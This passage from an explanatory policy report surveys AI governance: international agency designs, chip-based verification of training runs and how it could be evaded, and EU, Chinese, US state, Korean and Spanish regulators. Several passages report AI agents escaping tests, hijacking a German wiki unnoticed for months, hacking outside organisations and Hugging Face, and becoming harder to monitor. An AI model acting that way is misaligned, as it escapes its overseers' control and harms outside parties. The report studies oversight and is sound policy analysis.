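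Congress split the AEC partly to end this conflict between promotion and safety. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no reactors of its own to develop or sell. Research and weapons went to a new energy agency, which became part of the Energy Department three years later. After the 1973 oil shock, Congress also wanted one agency to develop every source of energy.

That reform did not cover the nuclear weapons plants, which continued to supervise most of their own nuclear safety. Congress gave them an outside safety board in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a government plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for weapons, and its contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. The government now expects to spend hundreds of billions of dollars cleaning up the sites of its nuclear programs. A secret national AI project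 with military uses would be more like the weapons plants than like a commercial power station. The officials responsible for delivering Heron before China built an equivalent would also decide whether Heron's test results were good enough.

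## An international AI agency

A national agency could stop Larkfield, the imaginary developer, from releasing its model Heron, but it would have no authority over a foreign company with an equally dangerous model. Economists call it leakage when one country restricts an activity and the activity moves to other countries or grows there. Supporters of an international agency cite leakage as the reason to create one, while opponents of regulation cite it as a reason not to restrict American developers at all.

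### How much would leak abroad

Trained models cross borders easily. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that running an advanced model takes far less computing power than training it, so many companies and governments can use one once they have a copy. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the best ones are now Chinese. If an American agency kept Heron off the market because it was too good at hacking, attackers could wait for a Chinese model with the same ability.

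They would probably wait months rather than years. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, and the best are still some months behind.

Moving the development itself is harder. Larkfield's data center is about as powerful as a million of the leading AI chips of 2023, and few countries could supply the chips, electricity and experienced staff. The United States can also restrict chip exports and apply its rules to any model sold to Americans. But these barriers weaken over time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of computing needed for a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continues, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $10 million in four years.

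A restriction that slows development eventually helps a rival more than one that only delays releases. If an American agency reviews each release for 30 days while Larkfield keeps working on the next model, a seven-month lead in released models shrinks to six months and stays there. If development itself slows, the lead keeps shrinking. Suppose American companies progress a quarter more slowly, as a 90-day wait between generations might cause, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies gain a quarter of a month every month and close a seven-month gap in 28 months.

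That calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A rival might ask Heron millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, gaining some of the benefit of Larkfield's work at a fraction of the cost. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models. In November, Reuters cited one unnamed US official as saying that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

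If the official is right, an American slowdown would also slow the Chinese companies, because they would have less to copy. They would catch up at closer to the calculated rate if the other two are right. Either way, rules that bind only American companies can delay the development of a dangerous ability by months or a few years, but not prevent it.

### What an international body could do

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new international AI bodies. Some of these bodies would only give advice, while others could forbid a company from training a model.

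The mildest proposals would have scientists establish what they agree on. Ho and colleagues suggest a Commission on Frontier AI modeled on the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. A shared account of the dangers could help governments that now disagree about whether there is a problem. But there is much less research on the dangers of advanced AI than on climate change, where the 234 scientists who wrote a recent assessment could draw on 14,000 papers. Companies also control access to many AI models, and findings may be out of date by the time governments approve them.

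An international body could also write safety standards and help countries apply them. This would save small countries from having to write their own and Larkfield from having to pass twenty different tests. But agreement among many governments is slow, and a model from last year's frontier may already be outdated and widely available. Ho and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of countries with frontier developers, or with relevant expertise, could deal with urgent risks first.

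Someone would then have to check whether countries follow the standards. Governments could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, let auditors examine their regulators, or admit inspectors to data centers. Governments tend to resist intrusive inspections that might reveal secrets, but they are reluctant to accept strict limits when they can't tell whether rivals are cheating. A more powerful agency could restrict development by withholding chips or refusing to approve a training run.

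Most countries have no frontier developer and little reason to join such a system unless they get something in return. Ho and colleagues therefore discuss a body that would buy or develop AI for countries the market serves poorly, much as the international partnership Gavi does with vaccines. It would have to avoid spreading dangerous abilities, which is difficult when the same model can help with medicine and weapons. Many countries also lack the infrastructure and training to benefit. Maas and Villalobos also include emergency warnings and joint research, for example in a multinational laboratory, among the functions they review.

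One body can have several of these functions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. Belfield would give an AI agency the same two duties. The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promotion and safety, and it let promotion override safety. But it also built reactors and bombs, which an international agency would not need to do.

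### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would assess countries and leave the oversight of companies to national regulators. Suppose a country called Marland wants to sell AI services abroad.

1. *Governments agree on minimum standards.* The IAIO writes them together with national regulators.
2. *Marland puts the standards into law.* It might license large models, the companies that train them and the data centers they use. Trager and colleagues suggest covering models above 10^24 operations and data centers with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Heron took 2,000 times as many operations, so today's negotiators would probably choose a higher threshold.
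3. *The IAIO audits Marland.* It checks whether the law meets the standards and whether officials can enforce it. If Marland can't afford a technical staff of its own, it can ask the IAIO to monitor its companies.
4. *Other countries act on the result.* They refuse products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and may also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.
5. *Marland has to do the same.* If it trades freely with uncertified countries, it loses its own certificate.

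The last step addresses a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a violator costs money and damages goodwill, so each government would rather leave it to the others. Under this plan, a government that failed to enforce the trade rules would itself lose access to the market.

Aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but it can't ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short, and China and the European Union have related policies. A government whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets therefore has a strong reason to improve its oversight. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study that found treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve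 their aims.

Countries would find it harder to keep out a forbidden AI model than a foreign airliner. A carmaker in an uncertified country could use one to design an engine, and a customs officer inspecting the car would not know. The plan also depends on the largest markets taking part, because a ban on American or Chinese AI would hurt the countries that imposed it. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, others could leave in turn.

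Countries are also far from having common rules to certify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the twenty jurisdictions covered mostly the same subjects in similar terms but differed in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define which models they cover, only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself.

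The design's main attraction for a country like the United States is secrecy. American officials would inspect Larkfield, so no foreign inspector would learn how it trained Heron. But other countries would have to trust those officials, who might be lenient with a company their government was counting on to beat China. Even the standards could give away secrets. If the IAIO suddenly cut its compute threshold by a factor of ten, every developer would suspect that somebody had found a much more efficient way to train models.

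### Chips in exchange for regulation

Belfield's International AI Agency would be closer to the IAEA, because it would monitor companies and data centers as well as national laws. A Secure Chips Agreement would support it by committing members to sell large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only to countries whose regulation the agency had found adequate.

Belfield expects the agency to grow out of work governments have already begun. National testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute would compare results, agree on methods and turn them into common standards. The agency would first check whether companies had published what they promised, then monitor data centers remotely, and perhaps one day send inspectors. Meanwhile, chipmakers would give each advanced chip a unique identity, and sellers would report every transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies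 would be enough to start: Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be held responsible.

Customs officers can stop chips more easily than software. Most countries need to buy chips from a supply chain controlled by the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling doesn't help for long, because new generations soon make old chips uncompetitive. The rule would also not affect most of the electronics industry, since fewer than one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to be covered.

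China is the main problem. Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, because the two powers are hostile to each other, China objects to American chip controls, and the United States fears spying. The United States already restricts China's access to the best chips, so threatening to withhold them would add little pressure. Offering to relax the controls in return for verified regulation might work better. Without China, the agency could still prevent other countries from becoming havens for careless developers, but it would not control the largest source of leakage. Strict controls would also give China more reason to build its own chip industry.

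### How inspectors could check a training run

Inspectors would look for something large. Suppose a country secretly wants to train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days, using leading chips of 2023 that average a third of their peak speed. It needs

10^26 ÷ (⅓ × 10^15 per second × 90 days) ≈ 39,000 chips.

With cooling, they would use about 50 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 American homes. That much power use is hard to hide from satellites and electricity records, though not impossible in a country that already has many large data centers.

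A registry would let inspectors check a country's chip count without seeing every chip. If 1% of the chips the country claimed to have were missing, checking 300 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of revealing at least one missing chip.

Chips could also help inspectors check where they are located. An inspector's computer would send a chip a cryptographic question and time the answer. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than five milliseconds, the chip must be less than 500 kilometers away. A cheater could make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but couldn't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel any faster.

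A similar test could show whether a chip is busy. The inspector would send it a calculation that needs most of its power, and a late answer would suggest that the chip was working on something else. The inspector would learn nothing about the other work, which protects Larkfield's secrets. Inspectors could find out more under a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are processing. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the fingerprints.

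These checks have several weaknesses:

- *Unregistered chips.* Random inspections reveal gaps in a list but not chips that were never on it. A country might smuggle chips, make its own or keep old ones that lack the new security features.
- *Ordinary work.* A data center that serves millions of customers is busy all day. Inspectors would need more than a late answer to tell a secret training run from normal business.
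- *Several sites.* A developer could split a run among data centers that are each too small to attract attention. Operators would have to share information about their customers to reveal the pattern.
- *Better methods.* If the computing needed for a given performance falls tenfold every two years, a run that takes 39,000 chips today will need the equivalent of 3,900 in two years and 390 in four.
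- *Later training.* A little further training can add dangerous abilities without attracting notice, and anyone with a copy of the weights can carry it out.

Verification through chips therefore works best for the largest training runs and for a limited time. It can show that a country is training a huge model without permission, but not whether the model is dangerous.

### Treaties to stop superintelligence

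Some campaigners want an agency to stop the most advanced development instead of supervising it. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute, a California nonprofit, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. Members would register every cluster more powerful than 16 leading chips of 2023, and outlaw research that brought superintelligence closer. People could keep using safe, existing AI applications.

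Inspectors could ignore clusters below that limit because they are too slow to break the ban. At a third of their peak speed, 16 such chips would need about six years to perform 10^24 operations. Many universities own more than 16, which makes the limit look extreme.

Other proposals are less detailed. Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI that would require an International AI Safety Agency's approval for large training runs and the deployment of AI systems. ControlAI proposes a ban on superintelligent AI and national regulators that could delete the systems of anyone who broke it. The regulators could do this only in their own countries unless governments agreed on a common ban.

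A ban would spare inspectors from having to decide whether Heron's successor was safe, because any training run of that size would be a violation. But it would also make cheating more tempting, since a country that secretly continued while everyone else stopped could gain a decisive lead. The ban on research would be even harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but would struggle to detect two researchers working out a better training method on a whiteboard. The draft concedes that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

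### The comparison with nuclear inspections

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority modeled on the IAEA, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper. The IAEA's work is largely accounting. Countries that have given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material. Inspectors check the records, measure the material, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it between visits. They aim to notice if about eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, go missing.

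Iraq showed the weakness of inspecting only what a country declares. It had joined the treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and found none missing. Meanwhile, Iraq ran a secret program to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the center. The IAEA learned the program's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors with much wider powers searched the country. An AI agency that checked only Larkfield's declared training runs could likewise miss a secret one in the next building.

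The IAEA responded by using intelligence from member states. Trager and colleagues explain that it protected those states' sources by letting only a few staff see the material and punishing leaks. In 1997 its members approved the Additional Protocol, under which countries can give inspectors access to more sites and let them test for traces of undeclared work.

Belfield argues that AI chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment because fewer companies make them. Other differences favor the nuclear inspectors.

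| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 for each type of controlled equipment | 1 to 3 companies at many steps of chipmaking |
| Amount needed | Nearly constant, because physics sets it | Falls as methods improve |
| Evidence left behind | Radioactive particles, sometimes for years | Heat and electricity use, only during the run |
| Copying | Each bomb needs new material | A stolen model costs almost nothing to copy |
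| Main targets of inspection | Countries without nuclear weapons | Countries with the most advanced AI |

The last and perhaps most important difference is that an AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, which compete with each other. The nuclear treaty's inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognized nuclear powers agreed to them partly because all five wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. If an AI agency followed the IAEA in referring violations to the UN Security Council, either the United States or China could veto any punishment.

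Another concern is that an international agency may take too long to build. The IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and got its strongest inspection powers only in 1997. Belfield replies that the agency began with small reactors and grew gradually until 178 of the UN's 193 members had joined. He also thinks that tests of AI models can produce the shared evidence governments need before they accept inspections. This is a plausible way to build an agency, but AI is progressing so quickly that even five years would be a long wait.

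### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have so far created international bodies that study AI, train people and hold talks, but none that carries out inspections. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first two sessions are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarizes evidence without recommending policies, and its mandate excludes military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

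China has founded its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, and WAICO is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes aims such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair" but mentions no inspections or binding limits. WAICO could help poorer countries get access to AI, but it is in a weak position to control frontier development because, of the founders named in these reports, only China has leading frontier developers.

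*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex* predicted this kind of result, with several overlapping institutions instead of one agency. Such a system can start quickly, because each institution needs agreement only among its own members. It also lets a government choose the institution with the least demanding requirements.

The most important talks for frontier models are between the United States and China. At a September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They had just held an earlier round of talks while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

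An incident channel resembles the 1986 convention under which countries warn one another of nuclear accidents. The channel requires neither side to accept inspections or slow down its companies. But a government can report only what it knows, and OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about the German website its agents had hacked. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

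Trump still opposes anything like a global regulator. At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he rejected global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The American agenda for the November dialogue was nevertheless fairly ambitious. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported. Gilad Abiri similarly argued in a Chinese opinion article, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. They could agree on a list of tests without creating an agency, and each government could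 then check its own companies without letting the other's inspectors in.

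## What existing AI regulators can do and have done

If the United States and China agreed on a list of tests, each would need a domestic regulator that could make companies run them. Some governments already have regulators with legal powers over AI developers. The European Union's regulator has had powers over frontier models since August 2026, and China's has vetted public chatbots since 2023. Several American states, South Korea and Spain have weaker regulators. In some ways these bodies are better evidence about a future agency than drug or reactor regulators are, but most have not operated for long.

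### What the EU AI Office can do

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, leaves most uses of AI to national authorities. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). These models include frontier models and many weaker ones.

Any developer that puts such a model on the EU market must generally document how it works, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses a "systemic risk," the developer must also test it, assess and reduce its dangers, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. In the data center of Larkfield, the imaginary developer, the model Heron would pass that mark after

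10^25 ÷ (⅓ × 10^21 per second) = 30,000 seconds,

or a little over eight hours into a ten-week run. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act. The Commission should therefore hear about Heron early in its training. Larkfield could argue that Heron is a harmless exception, and the Commission can also add dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

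Larkfield can release Heron without a license and wait to see whether the AI Office objects. The Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "a first tool of choice." If talks fail, the Office can demand documents and then test Heron itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), Larkfield may have to provide Heron's weights, its source code and every level of access Larkfield's own employees have. The Commission can also make Larkfield turn off logging during the tests so the company can't learn what the testers asked.

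If the Office finds a violation or a serious danger, it can require Larkfield to make Heron safer, restrict its sale, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of yearly sales is about 11 days of sales, so a long recall could cost Larkfield more than the largest fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

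The July regulation also lets the Commission act before it opens a case. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market. This is close to a power to block releases, but unlike a licensing agency, the Commission must first find an apparent violation. Larkfield might also challenge the power in court, because the Commission set it out in a procedural regulation.

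### The first four months of enforcement

The EU's rules for AI models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, it had to rely on companies' goodwill, and Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would get access, if needed, once the AI Office had its enforcement powers.

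Those powers took effect on August 2, 2026. On August 24 the Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In September a spokesperson said publicly that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

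The same month, the Commission confirmed it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the German website that the company's agents had taken over. The agents had used it for two months and written about 18,000 posts. The Commission would not say when OpenAI had sent it the report, although the law requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay." The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of five days for security breaches and 15 for serious harm. The code has no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without causing measurable damage. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, so neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office's had caught it.

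In October the EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had hacked outside organizations during tests. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews. In November it asked how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

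By early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has therefore used the mildest of its formal powers, and has not announced any fine or any order to change or withdraw a model.

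*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the Office with the European Commission's enforcement of its law on large online platforms. The Commission opened cases under that law within months but did not fine anyone in the first year. It opened its case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. If a case against OpenAI took as long, the length of task that models can complete would double six or seven times before the case ended, assuming METR's estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months held.

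### Whether the Act covers tests inside a company

The first cases may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The hacks happened during tests, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one it never released. Legal experts therefore doubt that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

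The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions," but that phrase refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory, so it poorly fits an agent that escapes from a simulated test. The Commission has a better argument if the same company already sells a related model in Europe, because the duty to assess that model's risks may cover how the company develops and tests it. A court may have to decide, and if the companies win, the AI Office will have little power over Heron during the three months when only Larkfield's own engineers use it.

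### Staff and the simplification law

The AI Office employs more than 125 people, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, but many of them promote AI or support research. The two units that enforce the Act had 71 people in the summer, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, which reported that about 40 more posts were expected to open during 2027. But McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described 38 additional people as part of the August launch, so it is unclear how many of the additional staff have started. Seventy-one people is only about two for each company that received a request in August. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

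With so few staff, the Office depends on what companies report. In an open letter in November, Pour Demain and other groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including how much computing power a company has used. Without such checks, a developer that understated the computing power used to train Heron could avoid the stricter rules until someone noticed.

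The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law passed in July to simplify the AI Act, put the Office in charge of most AI products whose maker also built the underlying model. If Larkfield sells a chatbot based on Heron, the Office supervises it, but if an unrelated company builds a chatbot on Heron, a national authority usually supervises it. The law left the duties for frontier models in place. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

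For the products it supervises, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. These powers cover products, not the underlying models, and would not let officials enter a laboratory in San Francisco. The law also makes the Office responsible for checking some high-risk products before they go on sale, through approved private bodies that the developer pays. These products do need permission before release, but the requirement depends on what a product is for, so Heron would not need permission simply for being powerful.

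### Registration in China

China requires companies to get permission before offering a chatbot or similar AI service to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and six other bodies put this requirement into force in August 2023 as part of measures on generative AI. It applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which includes almost any general chatbot.

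A company must register both its algorithm and its AI service. Officials are supposed to complete the algorithm registration within 30 working days of receiving a full file. To register the service, which takes longer, the company assesses its own model and submits the results, its test questions and an account of its training data to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials there test the model themselves before the national office makes the decision. The whole process usually takes several months. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until August 31.

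A national technical standard sets out most of the tests. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that challenges the political system or threatens national unity, followed by discrimination and breaches of business secrets and personal privacy. Reviewers read at least 4,000 samples of the training data, and 96% must be acceptable. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

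Judging by these pass marks, the system is far from a test for catastrophic danger. A chatbot that gives 50 offensive answers to 1,000 questions may be tolerable, but a model that gives a terrorist 50 useful answers about making a virus would be a disaster. An earlier version of the standard told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for these dangers. China's voluntary AI safety framework discusses them in more detail.

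Registration also applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company can train a model, use it internally or sell it abroad without registering. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American developers under this system, which suggests that requiring permission before release need not severely damage an industry. But a license for training or internal use would affect research much more directly.

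The CAC has by far the longest record of any regulator described here. It had registered more than 600 services by November 2025, or about one per working day, though many were narrow products. The number of officials who do this work is not public. The CAC can also order a service to suspend operations. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products, some of them unregistered. China's experience shows that a government can license AI on a large scale if it tests for things that officials can read on a screen. It is much weaker evidence on whether officials could judge Heron's ability to hack a power grid.

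### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Larkfield must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when it releases Heron. Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. That office, which mostly prepares for earthquakes and wildfires, cannot block a model, and only the attorney general can seek a fine. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

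Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably have to qualify under a different clause, which covers models that deceive their developers in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

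Because Larkfield writes its own plan, it could promise little and comply easily. But if a plan is detailed, critics can check whether the company follows it. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards its own plan required. OpenAI denied this. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, filed in November, is more forceful, but the courts have not yet ruled on it.

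New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, to assess large frontier developers and publish yearly reports. The department has long examined companies, experience that California's emergency office lacks. The Act's duties begin on January 1, 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. Illinois, the third state with a frontier law, adds a requirement for outside audits. Congress could override all three laws.

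### South Korea and Spain

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 22, 2026. The science ministry enforces it, with technical help from an AI Safety Institute that planned to employ a few dozen people. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations that meet further criteria must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. It promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so there is no evidence yet about whether the law's penalties change what developers do.

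Spain founded the EU's first national agency for supervising AI, AESIA, by decree in 2023. It opened in A Coruña the next year, with plans for about 80 employees. It supervises uses of AI, such as hiring software, and has no authority over frontier models. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide sales for banned practices, but Spain needed a national law to apply them, and its government approved a first draft only in March 2025. AESIA has mostly published guidance and helped companies prepare for the high-risk rules, which the simplification law has now delayed. If it suspects that Larkfield's own chatbot breaks the Act, it can ask the AI Office to step in, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

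### How the powers compare

The table shows what Larkfield would face if it released Heron in each place.

| | Before a public release | Largest penalty | Use of powers by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notice, testing and risk assessment | Recall; 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million | Information requests |
| China | Registration after content tests | Suspension; fines under other laws | Hundreds of approvals; removal of products |
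| California | A published safety plan and report | $1 million per violation | A lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack |
| New York | Similar to California, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None; duties have not begun |
| South Korea | Risk assessment and reduction | 30 million won (about $20,000) | No fines during the first year |

Governments commonly require AI developers to disclose or report information, but rarely require them to get permission before releasing a model. China is the main exception, and it mostly tests the content a model produces for the public. None of these governments requires a frontier developer to prove that a model is safe from catastrophic misuse before releasing it, so a country that adopted the MONITOR Act or ControlAI's licenses would have no direct precedent.

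The fines outside Europe are small for a frontier developer. If Larkfield earned $50 million a day from Heron, about half an hour's earnings would cover California's maximum fine for one violation, and less than a minute's would cover South Korea's. These laws depend more on publicity, lawsuits and companies' wish to stay on good terms with governments than on fines.

Officials have made the most dramatic interventions using older laws. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. Both regulators acted quickly because they already had broad powers and did not need to prove that the models were unsafe. These laws were poorly suited to regulating AI models, however. Italy could demand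 changes to how OpenAI handled personal data, and the Commerce Department could restrict foreigners' access, but neither law set a safety standard for models.

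## Whether an agency could measure the dangers and keep up

A steering agency, unlike regulators who rely on older laws, would repeatedly have to judge how dangerous models are. It would first have to decide which models or companies to examine. Every design, from the White House's classified benchmark to an international inspectorate, depends on doing both reasonably well.

### Choosing whom the rules cover

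Most laws and bills use a compute threshold, partly because officials can estimate the size of a training run before the model exists. According to Caputo (2025), this once made sense because regulators could see which companies were buying the resources for large pre-training runs. They could then predict roughly how capable the new models would be by using "scaling laws," which relate the size of a run to the model's abilities. The method depends on companies improving their models mainly by enlarging pre-training.

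In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1 beat other leading models at mathematics and programming without the huge increase in training that many people had predicted. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models in those subjects, and almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Such models improve when they have more time to think about a question, but a training threshold doesn't count the computation they use to answer. If Larkfield, the imaginary developer, gave its model Heron an hour per question instead of a minute, Heron might solve much harder problems with no change in the amount of computation used to train it.

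Even the training operations are hard to count. Suppose a smaller Larkfield model takes 7 × 10^25 operations in its final run, and Larkfield used another 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial training text and 2 × 10^25 on an attempt that crashed. The model is over the threshold if everything counts, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, but under it if only the final run does. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting repeated and discarded work, because developers could otherwise keep large parts of their projects out of the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder question: if Heron invents a more efficient design and Larkfield uses it to train a powerful model with little computing, should the new model count as covered because Heron was?

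A fixed threshold will also cover too many models as computing gets cheaper, and an agency with few experts would waste their time on ordinary ones. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, the European Commission can change its threshold as chips and algorithms improve, while California's law requires only a yearly reassessment. If thresholds are updated differently, a model could be covered in one place and not in another.

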